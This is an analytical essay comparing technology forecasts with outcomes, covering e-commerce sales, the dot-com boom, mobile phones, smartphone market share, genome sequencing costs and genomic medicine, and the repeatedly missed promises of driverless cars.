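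Forecasters then raised their estimates, and by mid-1999 they expected between $40 billion and $80 billion by 2002. The research firm Forrester forecast higher sales for later years, as reported in InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* and Forrester's own *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*. The table compares these forecasts with the Census Bureau's figures. The outcomes for 2000 to 2003 are sums of the quarterly sales in *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data service, and the 2004 figure comes from InternetNews' *Gov’s E-Commerce Stats Surging*.

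| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast sales | Census figure | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, private analysts | 2000 | $7 billion | $27.2 billion | 0.26 |
| 1999, range of forecasts | 2002 | $40–80 billion | $43.5 billion | 0.9–1.8 |
| 1998, Forrester | 2003 | $108 billion | $55.7 billion | 1.9 |
| 1999, Forrester | 2004 | $184 billion | $69.2 billion | 2.7 |

The last two ratios make Forrester look worse than it was, because it counted more kinds of sale than the Census Bureau. Its $108 billion included travel, which the Bureau leaves out. A later release, Forrester's *The web and web enabled devices will generate 269 billion in sales*, raised the firm's estimate for 2000 to $44.8 billion when that year was already well under way. This was 1.65 times the Census figure of $27.2 billion, a gap that did not come from long-range forecasting. If the same ratio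 applied in 2004, the $184 billion forecast was about 60% too high, which is still a large error for five years but much smaller than the table suggests.

Forrester also predicted that online sales would make up 6% of consumer retail spending by 2003. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* puts the share at 1.6% to 1.8% for the first three quarters of that year. This comparison is also unfair, because the two percentages use different totals. Forrester's $108 billion is 6% of $1.8 trillion, but the Census Bureau counted more than $3 trillion of retail sales.

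Forrester was right that online shopping would become a very large business, and most of its remaining error was about speed. It estimated sales of $20.2 billion for 1999, and its forecast of $184 billion for 2004 required them to grow by about 56% a year. According to the Census figures, they grew by about 26% a year from 2000 to 2004. Annual sales passed $184 billion in about 2011, so the growth Forrester expected in five years took about twelve. The delay ratio is therefore 2.4, or somewhat less if travel is included.

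Extrapolating recent growth would have been no more accurate. Online sales in the last quarter of 2000 were 70% higher than a year before. At that rate, they would have reached about $227 billion in 2004, more than three times the actual figure. Instead, growth fell to 18% over the following year and then recovered to around 30%.

### The dot-com boom

Investors made a similar mistake with much more money. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. Buyers could justify the prices of 2000 only if they expected large profits within a fairly short time, though nobody can score a share price as a dated forecast.

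Odlyzko thought the traffic claim had helped cause the boom. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Such growth would have made laying fibre extremely profitable, but much of the new fibre lay unused and many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt. Odlyzko also suspected that belief in such growth had encouraged people to invest in almost any internet company, since the first firm in each market might become impossible to beat. He estimated that new products on the internet still took about a decade to reach most of society, with the Web and browsers as the main exception.

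Investors misjudged Amazon and the online grocer Webvan in different ways. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the boom, and the company later became one of the largest in the world. Investors who bought at the peak had chosen a successful company but expected its profits far too soon. Webvan went bankrupt in 2001, so its investors were wrong about the company itself, although many people now buy groceries online.

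Market researchers were slow to change course. In the release that raised the estimate for 2000, Forrester's analyst said that online retailers had been "dropping like flies all year". The firm still forecast $269 billion in online sales for 2005, including $23 billion through televisions and mobile devices. That was about three times the Census Bureau's total of about $90 billion, or nearly twice the actual figure after the same rough allowance for differences in definition.

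### Trade between businesses

Forecasts of online trade between businesses rose even faster than those for online retail. In early 1998, forecasters suggested that this trade would reach $300 billion in the United States by 2002. That December, Forrester expected it to grow from an estimated $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion by 2003.

The highest worldwide forecast of online trade for 2004 was more than seven times the lowest. Datamation's *GartnerGroup projects worldwide B2B e-commerce market to soar to $7.29 trillion* (2000) reported a forecast that required trade between businesses to more than double every year from $145 billion in 1999. Forrester's *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004* included sales to consumers. At the end of 2000, the research firm eMarketer expected $2.8 trillion between businesses. MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) listed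 forecasts of all online trade as low as $963 billion. Gartner and Forrester even disagreed about the world economy's total sales in 2004. Gartner put them at $105 trillion, while Forrester's percentages imply about $79 trillion.

It is hard to say which forecast came closest, because the official figures measure something different. Large companies had exchanged orders over private data links, known as electronic data interchange, since long before the Web. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* counted this trade as e-commerce and found that business-to-business activity depended critically on these links. By its definition, one group of American wholesalers alone sold $320 billion electronically in 2002. That would make the 1998 forecast of $300 billion too low, though it may well have been too high if only trade over the public internet counts.

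The growth rate of those wholesalers' electronic sales, 12% in 2002, is more informative than the total. Even if internet trade was growing several times as fast as the older kind, it was not close to doubling every year. Forecasters had seen companies quickly move some of their purchasing online and assumed the rest would follow at the same speed.

### What experts expected of 2020

The forecasts so far were about quantities. Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked instead about life with the internet in 2020. In four surveys between 2005 and 2011, people working in technology, policy and research judged statements about it. These forecasts looked nine to fifteen years ahead, so they were not short-range, but most were about the effects of a technology already in wide use.

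Vogels, Rainie and Anderson revisited eight of these predictions at the end of 2020 in *Predicting the Internet* (2020). They thought many had been "on the mark" but gave no scores. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement, partly theirs and partly drawn from later remarks by the experts they interviewed.

| Statement about 2020 | Year asked | Experts' view | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
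| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Evidence on both sides and no agreed measure |
| Tolerance has advanced, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | The majority was probably right |
| Technology firms protect users from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Some firms resisted governments and some helped them |
| English has displaced other languages online | 2011 | 57% disagreed | The majority was right |
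| Virtual and augmented reality have spread widely | 2005–06 and 2008 | Views varied | More users, but still not mainstream |
| Work and personal time have merged, and people accept it | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Much merging, with acceptance less clear |
| Anyone anywhere can get very cheap mobile access | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Much progress, but not universal |
| Institutions are far more efficient and responsive | 2005–06 | 72% agreed | Slower change than expected |

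The experts agreed most strongly about intelligence and institutions, and neither forecast clearly came true. Only small majorities rejected the statements about tolerance and language, but those majorities did better. Eight predictions are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers chose them from a much longer list. The percentages also measure how many experts agreed with a statement, not how confident each expert was, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the experts were well calibrated.

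The interviews reveal more about what the experts had overlooked. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued that the internet would make people cleverer, said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. He had thought of the internet as a way to find information, but by 2020 people used it largely to interact with one another. Christine Boese, who had predicted greater polarisation, said she had still underestimated how far it would spread beyond the internet. Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed and thought they needed another ten years.

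David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, doubted that English would take over. He said it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. His forecast, which was about effort and incentives, held up better than many broader claims about how the internet would change people.

### The 900,000 mobile phones

The most famous failed forecast about mobile phones is poorly documented. In the early 1980s, a decade after its own marketing study had found no market for mobile phones at any price, AT&T is supposed to have asked the consulting firm McKinsey how many there would be in 2000. McKinsey reportedly estimated about 900,000. At the end of 2000, the American industry association CTIA counted about 109 million subscribers in the United States, around 120 times as many.

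The usual source for McKinsey's mobile phone forecast is *Cutting the Cord*, an article in *The Economist* of October 1999. *Cutting the Cord* lists McKinsey's reasons, which were that handsets were very heavy, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were very expensive. It adds that mobile networks were gaining 900,000 customers every three days in 1999. The article doesn't give the study's title or exact date. It describes the figure as a forecast for the whole world, though many later versions apply it to the United States. Against the world total of roughly 740 million subscribers in 2000, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 800.

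*The Economist* added that the forecast persuaded AT&T to leave the market. That may be too simple, because AT&T's break-up in 1984 gave its local cellular businesses to the new regional telephone companies. AT&T later paid more than $11 billion for McCaw Cellular, the largest American mobile operator, in a deal completed in 1994.

The story is plausible, and the underestimate would be enormous on either reading. But the figure was reported some fifteen years later, without the study behind it, so it is too weak to include in a calculation of forecast accuracy. It also wasn't a short-range forecast. If it referred to the United States, the mistake would have been clear as early as 1987, when the number of American subscribers passed 900,000.

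McKinsey underestimated total demand for mobile phones. According to *The Economist*, it described the phones of the early 1980s correctly but assumed that those on sale in 2000 would be much the same. Stoll made a similar mistake about paying for goods online. AT&T had made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, overestimating demand.

### The iPhone and Windows Phone

By 2007 hardly anyone doubted that mobile phones would sell, but people disagreed about which companies would sell them. Apple announced the iPhone that January. In an interview with *USA Today* in April, two months before the phone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer said there was "no chance" that it would gain significant market share. He thought Apple might get 2% or 3% of all phones sold, and said he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% of them.

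Ballmer's number held up for about three years, though people often quote it as an obvious blunder. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, was aiming for only 1% of the market in 2008, or 10 million phones, and Apple sold slightly more than that. The research firm Gartner put the iPhone's share of all mobile phones at about 3% in 2010, 5% in 2011 and 7.5% in 2012. Ballmer gave no date, so whether he was right depends on the year chosen. Apple's 2012 share was between two and four times what he had forecast.

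Ballmer's estimate for Microsoft was much less accurate than his estimate for Apple. He objected to the iPhone's price of about $500 and to its lack of a keyboard, which he thought would put off business customers. Apple cut the price within months, and operators soon subsidised the phone heavily. Other manufacturers copied the touch screen, mostly using Google's Android software. Ballmer misjudged what kind of phone people would want, which hurt Microsoft more than his underestimate of Apple did.

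Four years later, the research firms IDC and Gartner made the same kind of error with much better data. In February 2011 Nokia, then the largest phone manufacturer, announced that it would replace its ageing Symbian software with Microsoft's Windows Phone. IDC in March and Gartner in April forecast that Windows would be the second most popular smartphone system by 2015. The table gives the shares of smartphones sold, starting with Gartner's figures for 2010.

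| System | 2010 | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Outcome in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 23% | 45% | 49% | just over 80% |
| Windows | 4% | 21% | 20% | about 2% |
| Apple's iOS | 16% | 15% | 17% | about 16% |
| BlackBerry | 16% | 14% | 11% | under 1% |
| Symbian | 38% | under 1% | under 1% | close to zero |

Both firms overestimated Windows about tenfold. They foresaw that Symbian would disappear but seem to have assumed that most of Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia. Those customers mostly bought Android phones instead. The firms had expected Windows to be second in 2015. In July of that year, Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, mainly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia a year earlier.

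The no-change forecast would have beaten both firms on Windows, with an error of about two percentage points against their 18 or so, but it would have done far worse on Android and Symbian. Gartner also forecast the size of the whole market fairly well. It expected sales of about 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015, and manufacturers sold about 1.4 billion. Anyone who used its forecast to decide whether to invest in smartphones would have made the right choice, but a software company that used it to decide whether to write for Windows Phone would probably have lost money.

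## Why did genome sequencing beat its forecasts while genomic medicine fell behind?

The best-known forecasters in genetics also ran the research. Around 2000, they underestimated how cheap sequencing would become and overestimated what doctors would soon do with it.

A genome is all the DNA in an organism's cells. Human DNA contains about three billion pairs of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, and sequencing a genome means finding their order. The usual machines can't read a chromosome end to end, so laboratories break many copies of the DNA into fragments, read the fragments and use software to piece them together. The machines of the early 2000s read 500 to 600 bases at a time, and laboratories read each stretch about six times to catch errors and close gaps.

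### The Human Genome Project

At a University of California workshop in 1985, scientists expected a human genome to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Estimates rose over the following workshops, and by 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. The Human Genome Project began on 1 October 1990 with roughly that budget and a target date of 2005. It finished in 2003, after 13 years instead of 15, for a delay ratio of 0.87, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Only about $450 million of this went to sequencing the human genome itself. Much of the rest paid for maps, new technology and practice on simpler organisms.

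Competition may have helped. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome by a faster method. That autumn the leaders of the public project moved their own finishing date forward to 2003, and within months they also promised a draft covering 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, instead credited better technology, early success with the maps and growing demand for the data in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999). He and two co-authors were franker in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, 2012), a web page adapted from an article of about 2001, where they wrote that new sequencing machines and the private company had "further spurred the effort". Since the machines and the competitor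 arrived together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The two sides announced their drafts jointly in June 2000, so the public project's draft was at most a few months late. Its finished version was on time. These short-range forecasts were good, but they depended on a lenient definition of "finished", because the machines of the time could not read some highly repetitive regions. Other researchers filled in most of the missing 8% or so in 2022. If "complete" means every base, the original 15-year forecast has a delay ratio of just over 2.

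### The falling cost

From 2001 to 2022, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins directed until 2008, tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. The table gives the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, taken from Wetterstrand and LoTempio, and adds the average yearly fall.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
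| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 80% |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $562 | 22% |

NHGRI compares these costs with Moore's law, the long-run trend of computing power doubling every two years, which is equivalent to costs falling about 29% a year. Sequencing costs fell a little faster than that before 2007, then much faster for four years, and more slowly afterwards.

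The sudden drop in cost came from a new kind of machine. Older machines read DNA fragments separately in thin tubes, while the new ones fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. Each fragment was shorter, usually 75 to 150 bases, so laboratories had to cover the genome about 30 times instead of six, but sequencing still became far cheaper. In August 2007, NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* described several of these machines as newly on sale or a few months from release. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from October 2007 would have put the cost at about $850,000 five years later, but the actual cost was $6,618.

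NHGRI's figures are estimates. For most of the period the centres were sequencing other things, including chickens, honeybees and tumours, and staff calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same price per million bases. Real projects could cost more. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to ours, cost about $30 million, while NHGRI's estimates for a human-sized genome that year ranged from $13.8 million to $17.5 million. The estimates leave out quality control and most of the analysis, including working out what a person's variants mean. Wetterstrand and LoTempio add that the later genomes were cheap partly because laboratories could line up the fragments against the expensive first one.

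The institute has not continued the series beyond May 2022, so more recent prices have to come from manufacturers' claims. In 2020 the Chinese company MGI announced a machine on which some users could sequence a genome for $100. The American company Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome in February 2025. Such prices usually cover the chemicals and are calculated for a machine running at full capacity, so they are not comparable with NHGRI's estimates, which also include labour, equipment and overheads.

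### The $1,000 genome

In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NHGRI is a part, invited researchers to apply for two sets of grants. At the time, sequencing a genome cost $10 million to $50 million. The first set aimed to cut that cost a hundredfold in about five years. The second aimed to cut it ten-thousandfold, to about $1,000, which NIH thought might take "as much as ten years".

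The first target was almost exactly right. NHGRI announced the grants in October 2004, and its estimate first fell below $100,000 in October 2009.

The arrival date of the $1,000 genome is less clear. In January 2014 the sequencing company Illumina said its new system had achieved it, but to reach that cost laboratories had to buy ten machines together for about $10 million and keep them busy. NHGRI's estimate stayed above $1,000 until November 2019. Collins made forecasts before and after the 2004 target. According to a 2021 review of his early forecasts in the magazine GEN, around 2000 he expected to see the $1,000 genome by 2030. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010), he expected it in three to five years. The ratios below use whole years and, for the last forecast, the middle of the range.

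| Forecast of a $1,000 genome | Date expected | Delay ratio using Illumina's claim (2014) | Delay ratio using NHGRI's estimate (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, about 2000 | 2030 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| NIH's target, 2004 | 2014 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Collins, 2010 | 2013–15 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Sequencing clearly beat only the thirty-year forecast. The later forecasts were either right or too early, depending on the measure. By 2010 Collins had seen the cost fall about elevenfold in 18 months, and he allowed more time than that trend required, but the trend was about to slow. The 2004 figure was also a funded goal, so the funder had some influence over whether it was met. Collins (2003), in *Genomics*, had called the same price one of his institute's "most audacious goals" for the next decade.

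A prize for reaching the $1,000 genome turned out to be unnecessary. The Archon Genomics X Prize, announced in 2006, eventually offered $10 million to a team that could sequence 100 genomes within 30 days at $1,000 each, with no more than one error per million bases. The organisers cancelled it in August 2013, saying that innovation had outpaced the contest and that it no longer encouraged the changes it was meant to. Nobody had met the target, and NHGRI's estimate of the cost per genome that July was $5,550. But companies were already competing for customers, and the market was worth far more to them than the prize.

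### What medicine was supposed to look like in 2010

At the White House announcement in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", but he gave no date. WORLD's *Humbled science* quotes Venter as saying that year that there was at least the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", a forecast that can't be judged for decades.

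Collins's 1999 lecture was much more specific. He imagined a 23-year-old smoker called John who visits his doctor in 2010 with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests from a cheek swab and gets the results in a week. His risk is six times the average for lung cancer, four times for colon cancer and two and a half times for heart disease, but low for Alzheimer's disease and prostate cancer. The doctor prescribes a drug regimen chosen to suit his genes, which brings his risk of heart disease down to normal. John also joins a support group and gives up smoking.

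Doctors did not practise this way in 2010. Collins wrote that year that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals" and that its effects on clinical medicine had been modest. The ability to predict common diseases from genes was still "quite limited". Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* noted at the time that the speed of sequencing had surprised people, while personalised treatment had disappointed them.

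Yet in the same *Nature* article Collins concluded that a different set of his forecasts for 2010, from an old slide, had all come true, "with some caveats". He had forecast that predictive tests would be available for a dozen conditions, with ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and that many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine. He had also forecast that embryo testing would be widely available and fiercely debated, that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, and that access would remain unequal.

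The forecast of a law against discrimination was a real success, since Congress passed one in 2008. Predicting unequal access required no knowledge of genetics. The other forecasts were easy to meet because they covered what would be available or what doctors would begin to do, not whether patients would benefit. By 2010 companies were selling genetic risk predictions directly to the public. Collins bought them and found his results "riveting", though he doubted that many of them were valid or useful. A scorer can mark nearly all of Collins's forecasts on the slide correct, but has to mark most of his account of John's visit to the doctor wrong.

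Other versions of the forecasts were harder to meet. Collins and colleagues had expected tests for "many common conditions" by 2010, along with steps people could take to reduce their risks. GEN also lists a forecast for 2010 that does not appear on the slide: that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions.

### Why cheap sequencing was not enough

Genomic medicine fell behind mainly because of the biology of common diseases. Collins and colleagues thought that five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", contributed to diabetes. They also forecast, correctly, that researchers would begin finding genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years. In June 2010, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010) presented the first nine regions of the genome linked to type 2 diabetes. Researchers have since found hundreds, and most of them change a person's risk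 only slightly. John's results depended on a few genes having large effects. Collins did warn, in the lecture where he told John's story, that untangling many small effects was "a formidable task", but he left that uncertainty out of the story.

Treatments took even longer to arrive. Finding a gene that contributes to a disease may suggest a drug target, but someone then has to develop the drug and test it in patients. Collins described this process in 2010 as one of "long timelines, high failure rates and exorbitant costs". Cheaper sequencing speeds up the search for genes much more than it speeds up drug development and testing.

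Doctors also had to learn to use the results. The genetic counselling expert Laura Hercher told GEN that the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors in 2021, and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. She cited a study in which a significant number of women had both breasts removed after a test found a variant of unknown importance. The coalition that Collins had expected to teach doctors and nurses about genetics ran out of money and closed in 2013.

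Collins later extended his timeline. In HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* (2010), he said most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years". In 2014 he told Reuters that medicine was at "an inflection point" and that he had never expected an overnight effect. That was true, but his forecast for John had set a date eleven years ahead.

### What has reached patients since

In 2019, Michael Joyner of the Mayo Clinic and Nigel Paneth of Michigan State University argued that genetic risk scores for common diseases added little to what doctors already learned from factors such as age, weight and family history. They also argued that drugs matched to a tumour's mutations helped only a minority of cancer patients, often briefly. They thought funders should reconsider how much of the research budget went to genomics.

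Collins's forecasts have nevertheless done best in cancer. He and his colleagues expected that by 2020 doctors would analyse the genes of every tumour and choose treatment accordingly. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that he and his colleagues routinely use genetic markers to choose drugs, for example in lung and breast cancer. But GEN judged that the forecast had not fully come true, and Salk thought a shortage of treatments would still limit this approach even as researchers found more markers. Some of the best-known successes also depended little on the genome project. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001, blocks the product of a gene fusion that scientists had identified before the project began.

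The companion forecast for 2020, that doctors would routinely check a patient's genes before prescribing many drugs, did worse. Mary Relling, who ran one of the few comprehensive programmes, called such testing "relatively rare". Her reasons were that doctors were unsure how to act on the results and that insurance coverage was patchy.

Prenatal testing spread faster. Since 2011 companies have sold a test that sequences fragments of DNA from the pregnancy in the mother's blood. A laboratory can look for Down's syndrome by checking whether too many fragments come from chromosome 21. This needs very cheap sequencing but no understanding of how hundreds of genes interact. The test does not appear on Collins's slides for 2010 or 2020. Newborn screening also avoids the need to understand those interactions by concentrating on rare diseases, many of which come from faults in a single gene. England's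 Generation Study aims to sequence 100,000 babies to look for more than 200 treatable conditions, but this is still research, not routine care.

Gene therapy arrived late. American regulators approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and another for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019. Measured by approvals for two conditions, the delay ratio is 1.9, though GEN described the timing as "just a little later" than Collins had expected. Some trials had helped patients much earlier, so counting those instead would give a lower ratio.

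Gene editing, which changes DNA inside living cells, was mostly missing from the early forecasts. Researchers turned the bacterial system CRISPR into a practical editing tool only in 2012. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for his own mutation, which they had identified by sequencing his DNA. They and their collaborators developed the therapy in about six months.

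## Why did driverless cars arrive later than promised?

A van drove itself for 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987, more than thirty years before the public could take a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich ran the test with people on board who kept their hands off the controls. Brooks recalled the drive in the January 2018 post that set out his dated predictions. By 2012, Google's dozen test cars had covered more than 300,000 miles, and executives had begun to give dates for the arrival of driverless cars.

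### What the companies promised

In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years before people could experience them (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He expected many Google employees to try the cars within a year and the public to get them several years after that. The website Driverless Future took this to mean six years at most. *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported a looser forecast from the same event, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

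Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, told the TED conference in 2015 that his 11-year-old son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years. MyJoyOnline quoted him as saying his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the aim that July.

Three companies made promises within about two months of one another in 2016. Ford said in August that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service in 2021. It promised "high volumes" in its press release, reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), and expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, added that sales to private buyers would come later. Zimmer,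 in *Lyft Co-Founder*, predicted that most Lyft trips would be in autonomous cars within five years. In October, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told reporters he felt "pretty good" about a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch", according to Inverse. He also warned that checking the software and getting regulators' approval would take time, according to Fortune (2016).

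General Motors (GM), which owned the driverless car company Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019. GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the launch depended on progress continuing at its current rate (Insurance Journal, *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019*, 2017). He also told investors that the timing of removing the driver would depend on safety (Vanian, 2017).

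Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, announced in March 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its fleet. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) gave the date only as "the next few years", but Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars would join the fleet from 2020 and that the companies would build up to 20,000 in the first two years of production. The cars could make about a million trips a day, though Fortune (2018) described this as a theoretical capacity. In early 2019, Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Four years later, Brooks (2023) put the number at "solidly zero".

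The delay ratios below depend on what counts as arrival. Waymo let the public ride without a driver in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Where a row has two ratios, the first uses the Phoenix date and the second uses the San Francisco date. Ratios marked "at least" are for promises still unmet at the end of 2025.

| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
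|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | The public can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Phoenix suburbs 2020, San Francisco 2024 | 1.6 or 2.4 |
| Brin, September 2012 | Commercially available | 2022 | As above | 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | His son will not need a licence | Late 2019 | As above | 1.2 or 2.1 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume car without a steering wheel | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture in 2022 | None (plain miss) |
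| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are autonomous | 2021 | People still drive most Lyft cars | At least 1.9 |
| Musk, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Not done | At least 7.6 |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Paid night-time rides in San Francisco from 2022, business later closed | 2.2 for the first paid rides |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars | End of 2021 | Roughly 3,500 built or planned | At least 2.1 for a fleet that size |
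| Musk, early 2019 | A million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None without staff on board by the end of 2025 | At least 3.9 |

Brin's ten-year forecast was about right, but the five-year forecast he made on the same day was too optimistic. Musk's ratios are the highest partly because he allowed so little time, and dividing a delay of a few years by 14 months gives a large ratio. Urmson's remark about his son was a motivation more than a forecast, and "up to 20,000" committed Waymo to very little, but investors and newspapers treated such statements as dates.

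Zimmer also forecast the impact of driverless cars. He expected private car ownership to "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025, but this did not happen.

Brooks has tracked a larger set of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, on time or late. That is far below the 38% success rate for dated forecasts in published documents, but Brooks chose the list to illustrate the industry's excessive optimism, so it isn't a fair sample, and he judged the results himself.

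### Why a good demonstration proves so little

A demonstration can show that a car usually drives itself safely, but a driverless service needs failures to be extremely rare. According to Brin, Google's cars in 2012 were going about 50,000 miles between occasions when a person had to step in to prevent something dangerous, and people were still handling some situations, such as roadworks. He said this was "not good enough".

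Suppose a car has dangerous failures at random, on average once every 50,000 miles. The chance of a failure on a ten-mile demonstration ride is 1 in 5,000. The car would also complete the roughly 2,800-mile trip from Los Angeles to New York without a failure about 95% of the time, so a successful drive across the country would hardly distinguish it from a car a thousand times safer.

In a large fleet, a failure rate of one in 50,000 miles would show up within a day. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, so at that failure rate they would have had 666 dangerous moments, or about seven a day.

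Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, a distance 1,600 times the one Brin gave between failures. To close that gap in his five years, Google would have had to double the distance between failures almost 11 times, or about once every five and a half months. This comparison is too harsh, because most failures would not have killed anyone. But Brin also expected the public to hold driverless cars to a much higher standard than human drivers.

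A company also has to show that its cars are safe enough. To be 95% confident that they match the human rate of one death every 80 million miles on average, it would need to drive them roughly 240 million miles without causing a death. Google's whole fleet had driven about one eight-hundredth of that distance by 2012, and miles driven before a major software change may no longer count.

Rare situations make each further improvement harder. In an invented example, half of a car's failures involve double-parked vehicles, so solving that one problem doubles the distance between failures. Some years later, the car fails once in a million miles, and the remaining failures come equally from 1,000 different causes. Solving one of them adds only about 1,000 miles to the distance, or 0.1%. Each cause also appears just once in a billion miles, which Waymo's California fleet would need more than seven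 years to drive at its 2026 rate.

Real engineers do better, because they can recreate rare events in simulation and train software to cope with situations it has never met. But the example shows what was wrong with GM's reasoning in 2017, when the company based its confidence on "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months, according to SupplyChainBrain. That same week, reporters who rode in Cruise's cars saw them struggle with double-parked cars and traffic cones. These are everyday problems in a city, so fixing them would have produced rapid gains that could not last.

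Brooks saw a less common problem outside his San Francisco house in late 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on the steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out from the back, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze past. He had to walk towards the car three times to make it back up before it turned round. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and found another route.

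A rare event can also affect every car at once, which a calculation based on random failures leaves out. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They sent so many at once that a backlog built up, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

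### Rules, the Cruise accident and costs

Musk and others blamed part of the delay on regulation. California's 2012 law gave officials until January 2015 to write the rules, and the state required a licensed driver behind the wheel during tests until 2018. But Arizona had few restrictions, and Waymo was sending empty cars onto public roads near Phoenix in late 2017. Waymo still took almost three more years to open a driverless service to the public there, so regulation can't have been the main cause.

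Accidents had a greater effect on individual companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, despite having a safety driver on board, and Uber suspended its tests. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. GM stopped the service and closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

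The suspension applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) still treated the removal of the cars as a vindication of the sceptics, since robotaxis had also caused traffic jams and got in the way of emergency crews. Within six months of that article, anyone in San Francisco could use Waymo.

Money was another obstacle. GM had told investors it could cut the cost of a ride from about $2.50 a mile to less than $1 by 2025, and that each car might earn several hundred thousand dollars over its life. At the start of 2023 Cruise was losing $5 million a day while running about 32 taxis at night in San Francisco. Most of that presumably went to development, but few owners can sustain such losses for long. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion.

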